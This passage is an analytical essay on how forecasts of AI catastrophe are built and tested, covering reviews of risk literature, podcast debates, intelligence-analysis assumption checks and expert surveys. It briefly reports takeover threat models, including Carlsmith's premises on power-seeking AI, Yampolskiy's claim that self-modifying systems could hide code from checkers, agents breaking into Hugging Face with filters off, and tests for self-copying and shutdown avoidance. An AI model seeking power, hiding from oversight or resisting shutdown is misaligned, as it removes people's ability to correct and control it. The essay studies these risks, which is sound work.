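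The reviewers found calculations of time and probability "very widespread". Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more optimistic, suggesting that agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with ours) to about 0.05 percent. Turchin estimates a 5 percent chance of AGI within the next few years, and assumes that human-level AI will pose an existential risk as soon as it exists. His estimate is only about capability, so a reader who rejects the assumption can accept the 5 percent without sharing his alarm. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the people who publish them look like experts who can calculate the future. Other writers expect AGI to arrive suddenly, with little warning. Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in the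 corpus, replies that research productivity is falling and hardware progress is slowing.

The third and most striking result is that almost none of the authors discuss the chips, money, infrastructure, politics or law that AI development depends on. They treat AI as a free-standing agent whose abilities simply increase. Thorstad is again an exception, because he discusses the physical limits on shrinking transistors. Leggett, another exception, compares out-of-control AI with a corporate economy that pursues returns on capital regardless of the consequences.

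How much this omission matters depends on the claim. Dung's date needs an argument about chips and investment, because a long shortage could delay the event past 2100. Someone who asks only whether people could control a superintelligence already assumes that it exists, and doesn't need that argument. Bareis and colleagues do not separate these cases. They also give no counts, so "a considerable proportion" of the 81 papers could mean 25 or 50, and they do not report how often two reviewers of the same paper agreed.

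They turned their findings into questions that analysts and policymakers can ask about a text. They wrote the questions for alarming texts, but most have a counterpart for reassuring ones, added here in the right-hand column.

| Subject | Questions from Bareis and colleagues | Counterpart for a reassuring text |
|---|---|---|
| AI compared with people | Does the author infer progress from games and benchmarks, or equate human abilities with a machine's? Which metaphors describe the relationship? | Does the author infer safety from tests that a model failed? |
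| Loss of control | Does the definition of AI depend on something speculative, such as consciousness? Does the subject change from AI to AGI, and what would prove that AGI had arrived? Do superhuman abilities simply follow from more computing power? | Does the phrase "only a tool" replace an argument about what the system can do? |
| Time and probability | Do abilities grow linearly, exponentially or depending on events? Does the author treat the risk as calculable? Do the tone and imagery suggest a rupture? | Does the author assume a slowdown? What supports a word like "negligible"? |
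| Social and material setting | Does the argument cover economics, politics, ownership, infrastructure and regulation, or only theory? | Does the author take for granted that companies and regulators will react in time? |
| The speaker | Does the author, or the author's organisation, have an interest in drawing attention to AI? | Does either benefit if governments do nothing? |

An official without technical training could apply these questions to a report. The most useful question is what would prove that AGI had arrived, because an author who cannot answer it has made a forecast that nobody can check. The question about tone is the least useful, since a calm text can have equally weak premises.

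### What the databases and the coders leave out

Bareis and colleagues chose indexed papers because they expected peer review to ensure better arguments, and they acknowledge that this leaves out part of the field. That part is large, since an earlier review they cite found that blogs, books and other publications without peer review dominated the debate. The political episodes in their introduction, such as the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, began with campaigning organisations rather than journal articles. The omission of chips and money may therefore result partly from the choice of papers. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues does discuss such limits, but searches of journal databases are not designed to find reports of that kind.

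Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, criticises several of the books that a review of indexed papers misses. He complains that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) takes the possibility of superintelligence as obvious, and that Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) assumes that human interests are universal and free of conflict. But Grba describes no procedure for choosing passages, so a reader cannot tell what he passed over. He also objects that software built to pursue one goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Here Grba supplies and refutes a stronger premise than Bostrom's argument requires. Bostrom argues that power would help a machine achieve almost any goal, much as money helps people with very different plans.

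Bareis and colleagues have premises of their own. They want attention to move to present harms, such as the power of large technology companies and the policing of vulnerable groups, and they assume, as Nordmann and Rip did, that attention to one future takes resources from other problems. They also conclude that the AI catastrophes in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence does not establish this, because it shows only that most of the authors failed to argue for their premises, which could still be true.

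The same suspicion can apply to people who study present harms. Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, argues that AI ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems. He suggests that evolution has left people too quick to see minds in machines and to moralise whatever upsets them, and that the profession rewards ethicists for finding new problems. Critics of existential-risk research often want to put concerns such as algorithmic bias first, but he cites writers who consider that worry exaggerated. His evidence is thin. He compares numbers of Google results, and he admits that no study has tested whether AI ethicists are especially prone to seeing agency where none exists. His psychological account, even if correct, would explain why ethicists worry but would not show that any particular worry is mistaken.

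### Opposing arguments from a podcast

Whereas Bareis and colleagues coded whole papers, *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) breaks individual arguments into premises to look for where optimists and pessimists begin to disagree. The arguments come from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews with scientists, executives and writers often last two or three hours. The study came out in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers episodes up to number 493.

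Premises are sorted into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. A premise counts as factual if the speaker presents it as a fact, whether or not it is true. Two language models do each coding task independently, and a third compares their answers and makes the final decision. The models extract each conclusion with its premises and add any unstated premises the argument needs to hold together. They then pair optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and assess whether one person could hold both. If not, they look for the "root" of the disagreement, a conflict between premises that does not depend on any other conflict.

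Two human reviewers checked the extracted arguments. In November 2025 they questioned 11 of 109. After changes to the procedure, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation in June 2026 and found no invented content. One reviewer compared the output with model-written summaries of the interviews, so an error in a summary could have gone unnoticed. For the later steps, Truong and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another. In the debate about extinction, both working models found the same conflict 74 percent of the time, and they agreed on its exact location 60 percent of the time. This level of agreement is reasonable for mapping a debate but too low to rely on a single pair without reading the transcripts.

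The study's most useful result may be that apparent opponents often do not contradict each other. On extinction, 82 percent of pairs conflicted (7,526 of 9,182), compared with 37 percent on employment (869 of 2,358) and 26 percent on AI in social relationships (265 of 1,030). In most pairs about jobs, then, the optimist and the pessimist could both be right. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio do conflict. Both expect AI or automation to displace workers, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread by themselves and what society owes the people who lose out.

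Truong and colleagues trace the dispute about extinction mainly to premises about causes and forecasts, especially whether designers can anticipate what advanced systems will do. The dispute about employment depends mainly on whether earlier technological change is a guide to AI. Arguments about AI companions more often depend on values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that 80 percent of its conversations make users feel better immediately. In his own interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute such figures, but he prefers human company.

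In the first version of the study, speakers stated nearly all their factual premises, but only about half of their causal premises and fewer than 10 percent of their moral ones. This weakens another of its findings, that the two sides hardly differ on values in the debates about extinction and jobs. The sides will appear to agree if a model supplies moral premises such as "humanity being destroyed is bad" for both of them.

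The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman in an interview that arguments about uncontrollable superintelligence destroying humanity were unfounded speculation. This also contradicts Bareis and colleagues, who name him among those whose political ties helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. They appear to have assumed that powerful technology investors share the alarm about extinction.

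### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The computer scientist Yann LeCun told Fridman that superintelligence would arrive gradually. He said engineers would first build systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they made the systems smarter. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that AI systems would keep improving, eventually modify themselves and encounter malevolent people. The models coded these two forecasts as a root of the disagreement.

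The forecasts are compatible as stated, because a system could improve slowly for years and then start to rewrite itself. The conflict is over whether guardrails would last. LeCun's argument depends on guardrails that hold at one level teaching engineers how to build the next set. Yampolskiy thinks the guarantees fail once a system can modify itself, since it can store parts of its code where nobody is checking. The models coded this dispute as a consequence of the first, but Yampolskiy could concede that progress would be gradual and still deny that guardrails would last.

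A second root concerns recovery from failure. LeCun said that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, and he compared AI with jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades. Yampolskiy answered in his own interview that there is no second chance with an existential risk. LeCun's argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that people will survive earlier failures and learn enough from them to prevent a fatal one. The break-in at Hugging Face was survivable, but that does not show that later failures will be.

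Yampolskiy's argument also lacks a premise. He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but the same is true of bridges and aircraft. To show that catastrophe is probable, he must assume that any system without guaranteed safety will eventually fail fatally. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, which is compatible with there being no guarantee. The two positions therefore probably fail the study's own test for a disagreement.

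From the same two interviews, the models identified one root disagreement in the first version of the study and three in the revised version. They labelled the first version's disagreement factual: LeCun held that design can control AI behaviour, and Yampolskiy held that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The revised version has one disagreement about a forecast, one about a cause and one about a fact. Yampolskiy's argument had 31 premises in the first version and 8 in the revised version, which compares a narrower conclusion. Unstated premises appeared in 96 percent of reasoning chains in the first version and 76 percent of conclusions in the revised version. These figures count slightly different things, but they suggest that the number of hidden assumptions a coder finds depends partly on the procedure.

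### A missing premise may still be true

Truong and colleagues say they do not judge whether any premise is sound. Close reading can establish that an argument needs an unstated premise, and it can show that two opponents are arguing about different things. Counting unstated premises does not show who is right, because a speaker can state every premise and be wrong about all of them. So although pessimistic conclusions had a smaller share of unstated premises than neutral ones in the first version, that does not show the pessimistic conclusions are correct.

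Some unstated premises deserve more investigation than others. Five of Yampolskiy's in the first version were moral, such as that extreme, unending suffering is bad, and ministries don't need to investigate those. LeCun's unstated premise that AI safety will develop as it did for other complex technologies deserves much more attention, because his reassurance depends on it. Before anyone gives such a premise a probability and multiplies it with others, somebody has to look for evidence outside the transcript. For LeCun's premise, that evidence would be a record of past AI failures, the repairs that followed, and whether those repairs still worked in the next generation of models.

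## Procedures for listing and grading assumptions

Armies and intelligence agencies have looked for unstated premises in their own work for decades, because they must act on forecasts they can rarely test beforehand. Once they have written a premise down, they have to judge how much depends on it, how good the evidence for it is, and what event would show that it has failed.

### The key assumptions check

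The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* is a handbook for analysts who must work with incomplete and ambiguous information. The key assumptions check, one of the simplest techniques in such handbooks, has four steps.

1. Write the current judgement down where the whole team can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the judgement to hold.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and whether it would stay true if conditions changed.
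4. Keep the premises that the judgement cannot do without, and note what information would undermine each one.

During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, many investigators and commentators pictured a lone white man in a white van. The killers were two Black men in a blue car. The search depended on the assumption about the van, because officers were stopping vans. Following step 3 could have led them back to the few witnesses whose accounts supported that assumption.

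American intelligence agencies heavily promoted structured analytic techniques after their failure over Iraqi weapons. But Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis. Artner and colleagues read 29 long CIA papers from two weeks in July 2014. Six openly used a structured technique, and one of those was built on an assumptions check. The CIA analysts identified four key assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps, what would follow if it was wrong, and any sign that it had once been true but no longer was. The reviewers thought the paper would help specialists more than a senior official who wanted a single forecast.

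### Planning for an assumption to fail

RAND researchers developed a longer procedure for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer extrapolate from the Soviet threat. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from a finished plan and works backwards to the claims about the future that it rests on. The report calls the load-bearing claims "important"; the term "load-bearing" appears in Dewar's 2002 book of the same title.

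The planner looks first for statements that reflect a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful, because an army that prefers attack to defence must believe something about its enemies. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, because any army would want that. Dewar and colleagues at RAND worked with the drafters of the Army's concept for future battles, and the two groups agreed on 23 assumptions in the draft, 15 stated and 8 unstated. Of the examples the RAND team published, only the unstated ones were arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective. The team found it partly by noticing that the drafters never discussed what to do if the weapons failed. Policy Horizons Canada (2018) has a quicker version, in which officials write assumptions on sticky notes, including any that entered policy decades ago and still shape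 it.

Next, the planner identifies which of these assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly fail before a fixed date. Without a date, every assumption would count as vulnerable. The planner then gives each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable a signpost, which is an observable event that shows the assumption is weakening. A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake.

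The last two steps are shaping actions, which are meant to make an assumption hold or fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date and an unreliable car, repairing the car is shaping and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is hedging. With a forecast of harm, people want the assumptions to fail, so hedging means preparing for them to hold. A bank could refuse to let AI agents change live payment records, to make one of the assumptions behind the outage forecast fail, and rehearse a week without its network in case they all hold.

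Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and propose to judge it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because people can like a method that doesn't make them more accurate. Dewar's later evidence consists of anecdotes. In one, from 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed a continuing boom, and the market fell before the company had fully considered the alternative.

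### Experiments on structured techniques

Experimenters have mostly tested a different technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws up a table of hypotheses and evidence, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Artner and colleagues list the older results. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one of two experiments published in 2000 and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, the competing-hypotheses technique reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for their existing view, but only among those who were not intelligence professionals. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made groups more confident in the view they already held.

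Fifty British intelligence analysts took part in a more direct test. They read about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes, with statistics on 12 traits such as age and language, and estimated the probability that he belonged to each. Half had just learned the competing-hypotheses technique and had to use it, and the others worked as they liked. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent with the technique and 154 percent without it. The average error per probability was 26 percentage points with the technique and 21 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the technique does harm. But it gives no sign that the technique improves accuracy, even though the trained analysts were much better at telling which traits were informative. Rescaling everybody's probabilities to total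 100 percent cut the average error by about a third.

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* adds that the usual layout of the table, with hypotheses across the top, may be less helpful than listing them down the side. Encouragingly, Mandel (2015) found in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* that 43 analysts' probabilities became more consistent with one another after brief instruction in how to organise statistical information. He compared the same people before and after, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

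None of these experiments tested the key assumptions check, and Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique corrects the errors it targets. Officials often reply that an imperfect technique is better than nothing, but *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* calls that belief probably wrong. Still, a list of assumptions is useful even if it doesn't make its author more accurate, because it helps other people find the author's mistakes.

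### Scoring the evidence

A list of assumptions does not distinguish measured facts from guesses. In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed the pedigree matrix for grading the numbers that scientists supply to policymakers. A rater scores each number, often from 0 to 4, on questions such as how directly it measures the thing of interest, how much data supports it, how sound the method was and whether anyone has checked the result independently. Penny Kloprogge, Jeroen van der Sluijs and Arthur Petersen adapted the matrix to assumptions in 2011. Their raters also ask whether the analyst had alternatives, whether other experts would have made the same assumption, and whether the analyst's interests may have influenced the choice.

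The table below applies these procedures to an invented forecast that AI agents will cause a 10-billion-dollar outage by 2029. Its rows are the five steps from test to loss, plus the condition that policy does not change. For brevity, each row gets one overall score. A score of 4 means repeated, independently checked measurement in the real setting, a 2 means evidence from a setting that differs in known ways, and a 0 means a guess.

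| Assumption | Evidence | Score | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can disable systems whose failure costs billions | Versions of Claude Mythos completed simulated attacks on an office network and an industrial control system | 2 | An agent shuts down a full-scale copy of a payment system |
| Such agents run there, or attackers have them | Agents are on sale, but vendors can monitor commercial models and cut them off | 1 | A freely downloadable model matches Mythos Preview on the office-network test |
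| Agents do outside the test what they did inside it | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, with their safety filters off | 2 | A released agent breaks into a company with its filters on |
| The defences fail | Some real defences failed at Hugging Face; the simulations had no active defenders | 1 | Agents beat a live security team in more than half of independent tests |
| The damage reaches 10 billion dollars | A vendor's estimate for an outage at Cloudflare that had nothing to do with AI | 1 | Insurers put one agent-caused outage above 1 billion dollars |
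| Companies and governments carry on as now | None beyond habit | 0 | A large economy restricts agents in critical systems |

The last row scores 0 because nobody has good evidence that companies and governments will carry on as now, though they may well do so. Another rater could reasonably score most rows a point higher or lower. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports two controlled experiments in which assessors struggled to apply the official American standards for intelligence analysis reliably, so at least two people should score each row and compare their reasons. Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide* recommends keeping such a record in one place, because assumptions go out of date.

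A pedigree score doesn't measure how much the forecast depends on the assumption. Modellers measure that with sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input and see how far the result moves. If each of the six assumptions has an 80 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the forecast has a 26 percent chance, and cutting any one of them to 40 percent halves it. It is therefore useful to find which estimates could plausibly be off by a factor of two, starting with the poorly evidenced ones. Changing one input at a time can also miss important combinations. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed in 2010 that with ten inputs, all the points such an analysis tries lie inside a region that fills only a quarter of one percent of the possible combinations. Modellers address this by trying thousands of random combinations, and forecasters need to do the same for dates they read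 off trend lines.

Sensitivity analysis takes the model as given, so Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in 2013 to examine why a model was built and how people use it. An auditor asks whether the mathematics is there to persuade, looks for unstated assumptions, and checks whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainties. The modellers should find their own sensitive assumptions before publication, let outsiders inspect the model, run a full uncertainty analysis, and check that they are answering the right question. An outage model that counts only money could have every calculation right and still leave out 40 deaths from a hospital closure that costs very little.

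### What happens when the steps are multiplied

All six assumptions in the table have to hold for the forecast to be right. If they are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the forecast has a 53 percent chance. At 70 percent each, the forecast's chance is 12 percent, and at 50 percent each, it is less than 2 percent.

Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, published the last of these calculations in August 2015. He divided the race for the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave Donald Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One result cannot refute a 2 percent estimate, but the stages were not independent. A candidate who had survived the early scrutiny and won the first states would be much stronger than most people had believed in August, and so more likely to survive the rest.

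The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose agents are equally likely to turn out strong or weak, and each of the six steps has a 95 percent chance if they are strong and a 45 percent chance if they are weak. The chance that all six steps happen is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.45⁶, which is 37 percent. Each step has a 70 percent chance overall, and multiplying those six chances wrongly gives 12 percent. A forecaster can get the correct answer by estimating the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplying. Those chances rise from 70 percent to 79, 86, 90, 93 and 94 percent, because each success is further evidence that agents are strong.

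Dependence can also lower the combined chance. If an early break-in prompts banks to replace their defences, success at step 3 makes success at step 4 less likely. Without information about how the steps are related, six steps estimated at 70 percent each could have a combined chance anywhere from 0 to 70 percent. Even at 90 percent each, the range is 40 to 90 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for how splitting a claim into steps lowers the probability forecasters give it. They seldom raise their estimates for later steps enough to account for the assumed success of earlier ones. They are also reluctant to write 99 percent. If ten steps each warrant 99 percent, the product is about 90 percent, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 90 percent gets about 35 percent.

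Judging a claim without splitting it can also bias a forecast. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave it a higher probability than others gave to a break for any reason, although the first can't be more likely than the second. The added detail made the story more believable. Splitting a claim into alternative routes also tends to raise the total. In experiments with undergraduates that Mandel published in 2005, the probabilities of terrorism by Al Qaeda and by others added up to 2.4 times the probability that students gave to terrorism as a whole. A forecaster can therefore get a low number by listing steps and a high one by listing routes. It is worth doing both, then estimating the whole claim directly.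 If the three estimates are far apart, at least one is wrong.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind in the AI debate is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made public in April 2021. Carlsmith asked whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and he gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

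1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that make and carry out strategic plans: 65 percent.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
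5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Doubling the product requires only raising both of the 40 percent estimates to 57 percent. If premise 3 were certain, the total would rise from 5.1 to almost 13 percent, but if premise 6 were certain, it would rise only to 5.4. Somebody who wants to test the forecast should therefore spend their time on whether engineers can build capable systems that do not seek power, and very little on whether losing all power would be a catastrophe.

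Carlsmith's method makes it easy for readers to say exactly where they disagree with him. Reviewers who gave their own probabilities reached totals from far below 1 percent to well above 50 percent, so the structure does not determine the answer. A reader who quotes "5 percent" without the six premises leaves out the most valuable part of the work. The figure also covers only one route to harm, so it excludes cases such as a group of people using obedient AI systems to seize power.

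### From steps to losses

Two papers from December 2025 go further by estimating the size of the harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that AI developers base their safety thresholds on capability rather than risk. Their procedure has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios by attacker, target and method, break each into quantities that somebody can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. They then pick indicators, such as scores on a test of hacking skill, and ask experts how far a given score would change each quantity. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of losses.

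The risk from cyberattacks can be broken into four quantities. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, that 2 percent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs 10 million dollars. The expected loss is 40 million dollars a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the loss rises to 160 million. A test of hacking skill is therefore not enough, because the rise in attempts contributes as much to this fourfold increase as the rise in the success rate.

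Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to learn from mistakes. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no such rise, the model clearly needs revising. But they acknowledge that there is little data on harm AI has caused, so for now most of the inputs are expert judgements. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as job losses. Random draws carry each expert's uncertainty through to the total, but they will not reveal a scenario that nobody included.

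Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that AI risk analysis is held back mainly because nobody has thought of many of the possible disasters and analysts rely too much on past experience. They take American terrorism insurance as their model. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. It specified the wind direction and the amount of explosive. No such attack had happened, but insurers could still count the buildings and employees in its path.

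Carpenter and colleagues propose a regular process for AI in which one team writes detailed scenarios, a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each, and decision-makers receive a summary. The groups are separate because people who have spent weeks on a scenario are poor judges of its probability. Separating them can also correct alarm, since an underwriter may assign a very low probability to a frightening scenario. The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from all the events that occur in it. An event that costs 10 billion dollars and happens once in 50 years on average adds 200 million dollars a year to the expected loss.

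The weak point is the underwriters' evidence. They know what an office block in Atlanta is worth and roughly how far radioactive dust travels, but they have no comparable records for a swarm of AI agents. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios with many causes and details. Detail helps underwriters price a loss, but Tversky and Kahneman found that it also makes forecasters overestimate an event's probability. The underwriters should probably estimate the cost from the full scenario and the probability from a bare description of the event.

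*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to plan without estimating how likely each scenario is. For each of a varied set of scenarios, raters judge whether a government would need a given capability, such as shutting down a data centre, and whether it could use that capability in time. They state their reasons before choosing from coarse scales, because the judgments of a few people cannot support fine distinctions. In the pilot, most rules for setting priorities produced nearly the same ranking, which suggests that a government could begin preparing before it agrees on the probabilities. But the team had rated only 13 of its 65 government capabilities, with at most two raters for each, and it does not claim that its scenarios are representative.

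## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and what a probability means

Most of the probabilities in forecasts of AI harm come from asking people, which researchers call elicitation. Even the risk models of Murray and colleagues rely mainly on numbers that experts supplied. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about ten of them. A 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity can't be checked this way, because there is no series of similar forecasts to compare with outcomes. It is a degree of belief, meaning that the speaker thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

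Such a belief can still be well or badly founded. Elicitation helps when it makes people state which event they are forecasting, which past cases they start from, and where they disagree with someone who gives a different number. The past cases are the reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate.

### Every task or every job

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered. Of these, 1,714 estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered a similar question about every occupation. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116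 for occupations, the two dates that Sarma and colleagues cite.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay, but both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about occupations had also just given dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon, and had tried to name one of the last jobs to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give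 a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

Forecasts also depended on whether respondents were given a probability and asked for the year, or given a year and asked for the probability. Machines that can do every task had an even chance of arriving within 17 years according to the first group's answers, and within 34 years according to the second group's.

AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the two dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. The respondents answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

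### How 5 percent became 10

The survey's most quoted result is the median estimate of the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in the new edition. A small shift in answers can double the median in this way, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. The share who did so rose from 47 percent in 2023 to 51 percent across all three versions of the question in the new edition.

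The same thing happened within the 2023 edition. One version of the question asked only about extinction or disempowerment that results from humans' inability to control AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself, yet the median answer was 10 percent. Here too, 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, and a difference of four points between two groups of this size could be chance.

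The mean in the new edition was 18.3 percent, higher than the median of 10 percent because a quarter of respondents answered 25 percent or higher. A journalist could accurately report either figure. Both include outcomes in which humanity survives but is disempowered, so neither is the probability of extinction alone.

The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 percent to nearly the same question before the event began. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. Their agreement with the researchers' latest median is weak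 support for it, because the models learned from text in which people had already discussed such numbers.

The largest known effect of format comes from a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds of "1 in X". The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) notes that the second figure is 750,000 times lower. The odds version also listed examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the odds and how much from the examples. One of the institute's employees expected specialists to be less easily swayed. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change a forecast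 by a factor of 750.

### A tournament meant to produce agreement

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gave people far more time than a questionnaire does. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, whose predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments had been unusually accurate, and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and commented on one another's. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept.

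The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters, so it rewarded participants for writing reasons that persuaded others and for predicting what the other participants would forecast.

By the end of the tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent. Grace and colleagues give 95 percent intervals of 0.49 to 10 percent for the specialists and 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters. These intervals show how precisely the tournament measured each group's median, not how unsure individual forecasters were or where the true risk is 95 percent likely to lie.

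Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the comments beneath that announcement, participants blamed slow written exchanges, hasty notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Before the tournament, 42 percent of specialists and 9 percent of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting, and that movement has long treated AI as a major danger. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so the forecasts may partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

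### What the sceptics and the concerned disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. Half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other half were specialists worried about AI, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

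The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* tests several explanations for this stalemate. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not a good explanation. The groups also largely agreed that AI would become powerful. Sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave an 88 percent chance.

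The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks a certain test is equally likely to come out either way. If a bad result would raise the estimate to 25 percent, a good one must lower it to 15, or 20 was not the forecaster's real estimate. With a good crux, these two numbers are far apart. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by about 1.2 points.

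The groups disagreed much more about what powerful AI would lead to. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each group's date follows fairly naturally from its choice of reference class, and no test before 2030 will show which class AI belongs to.

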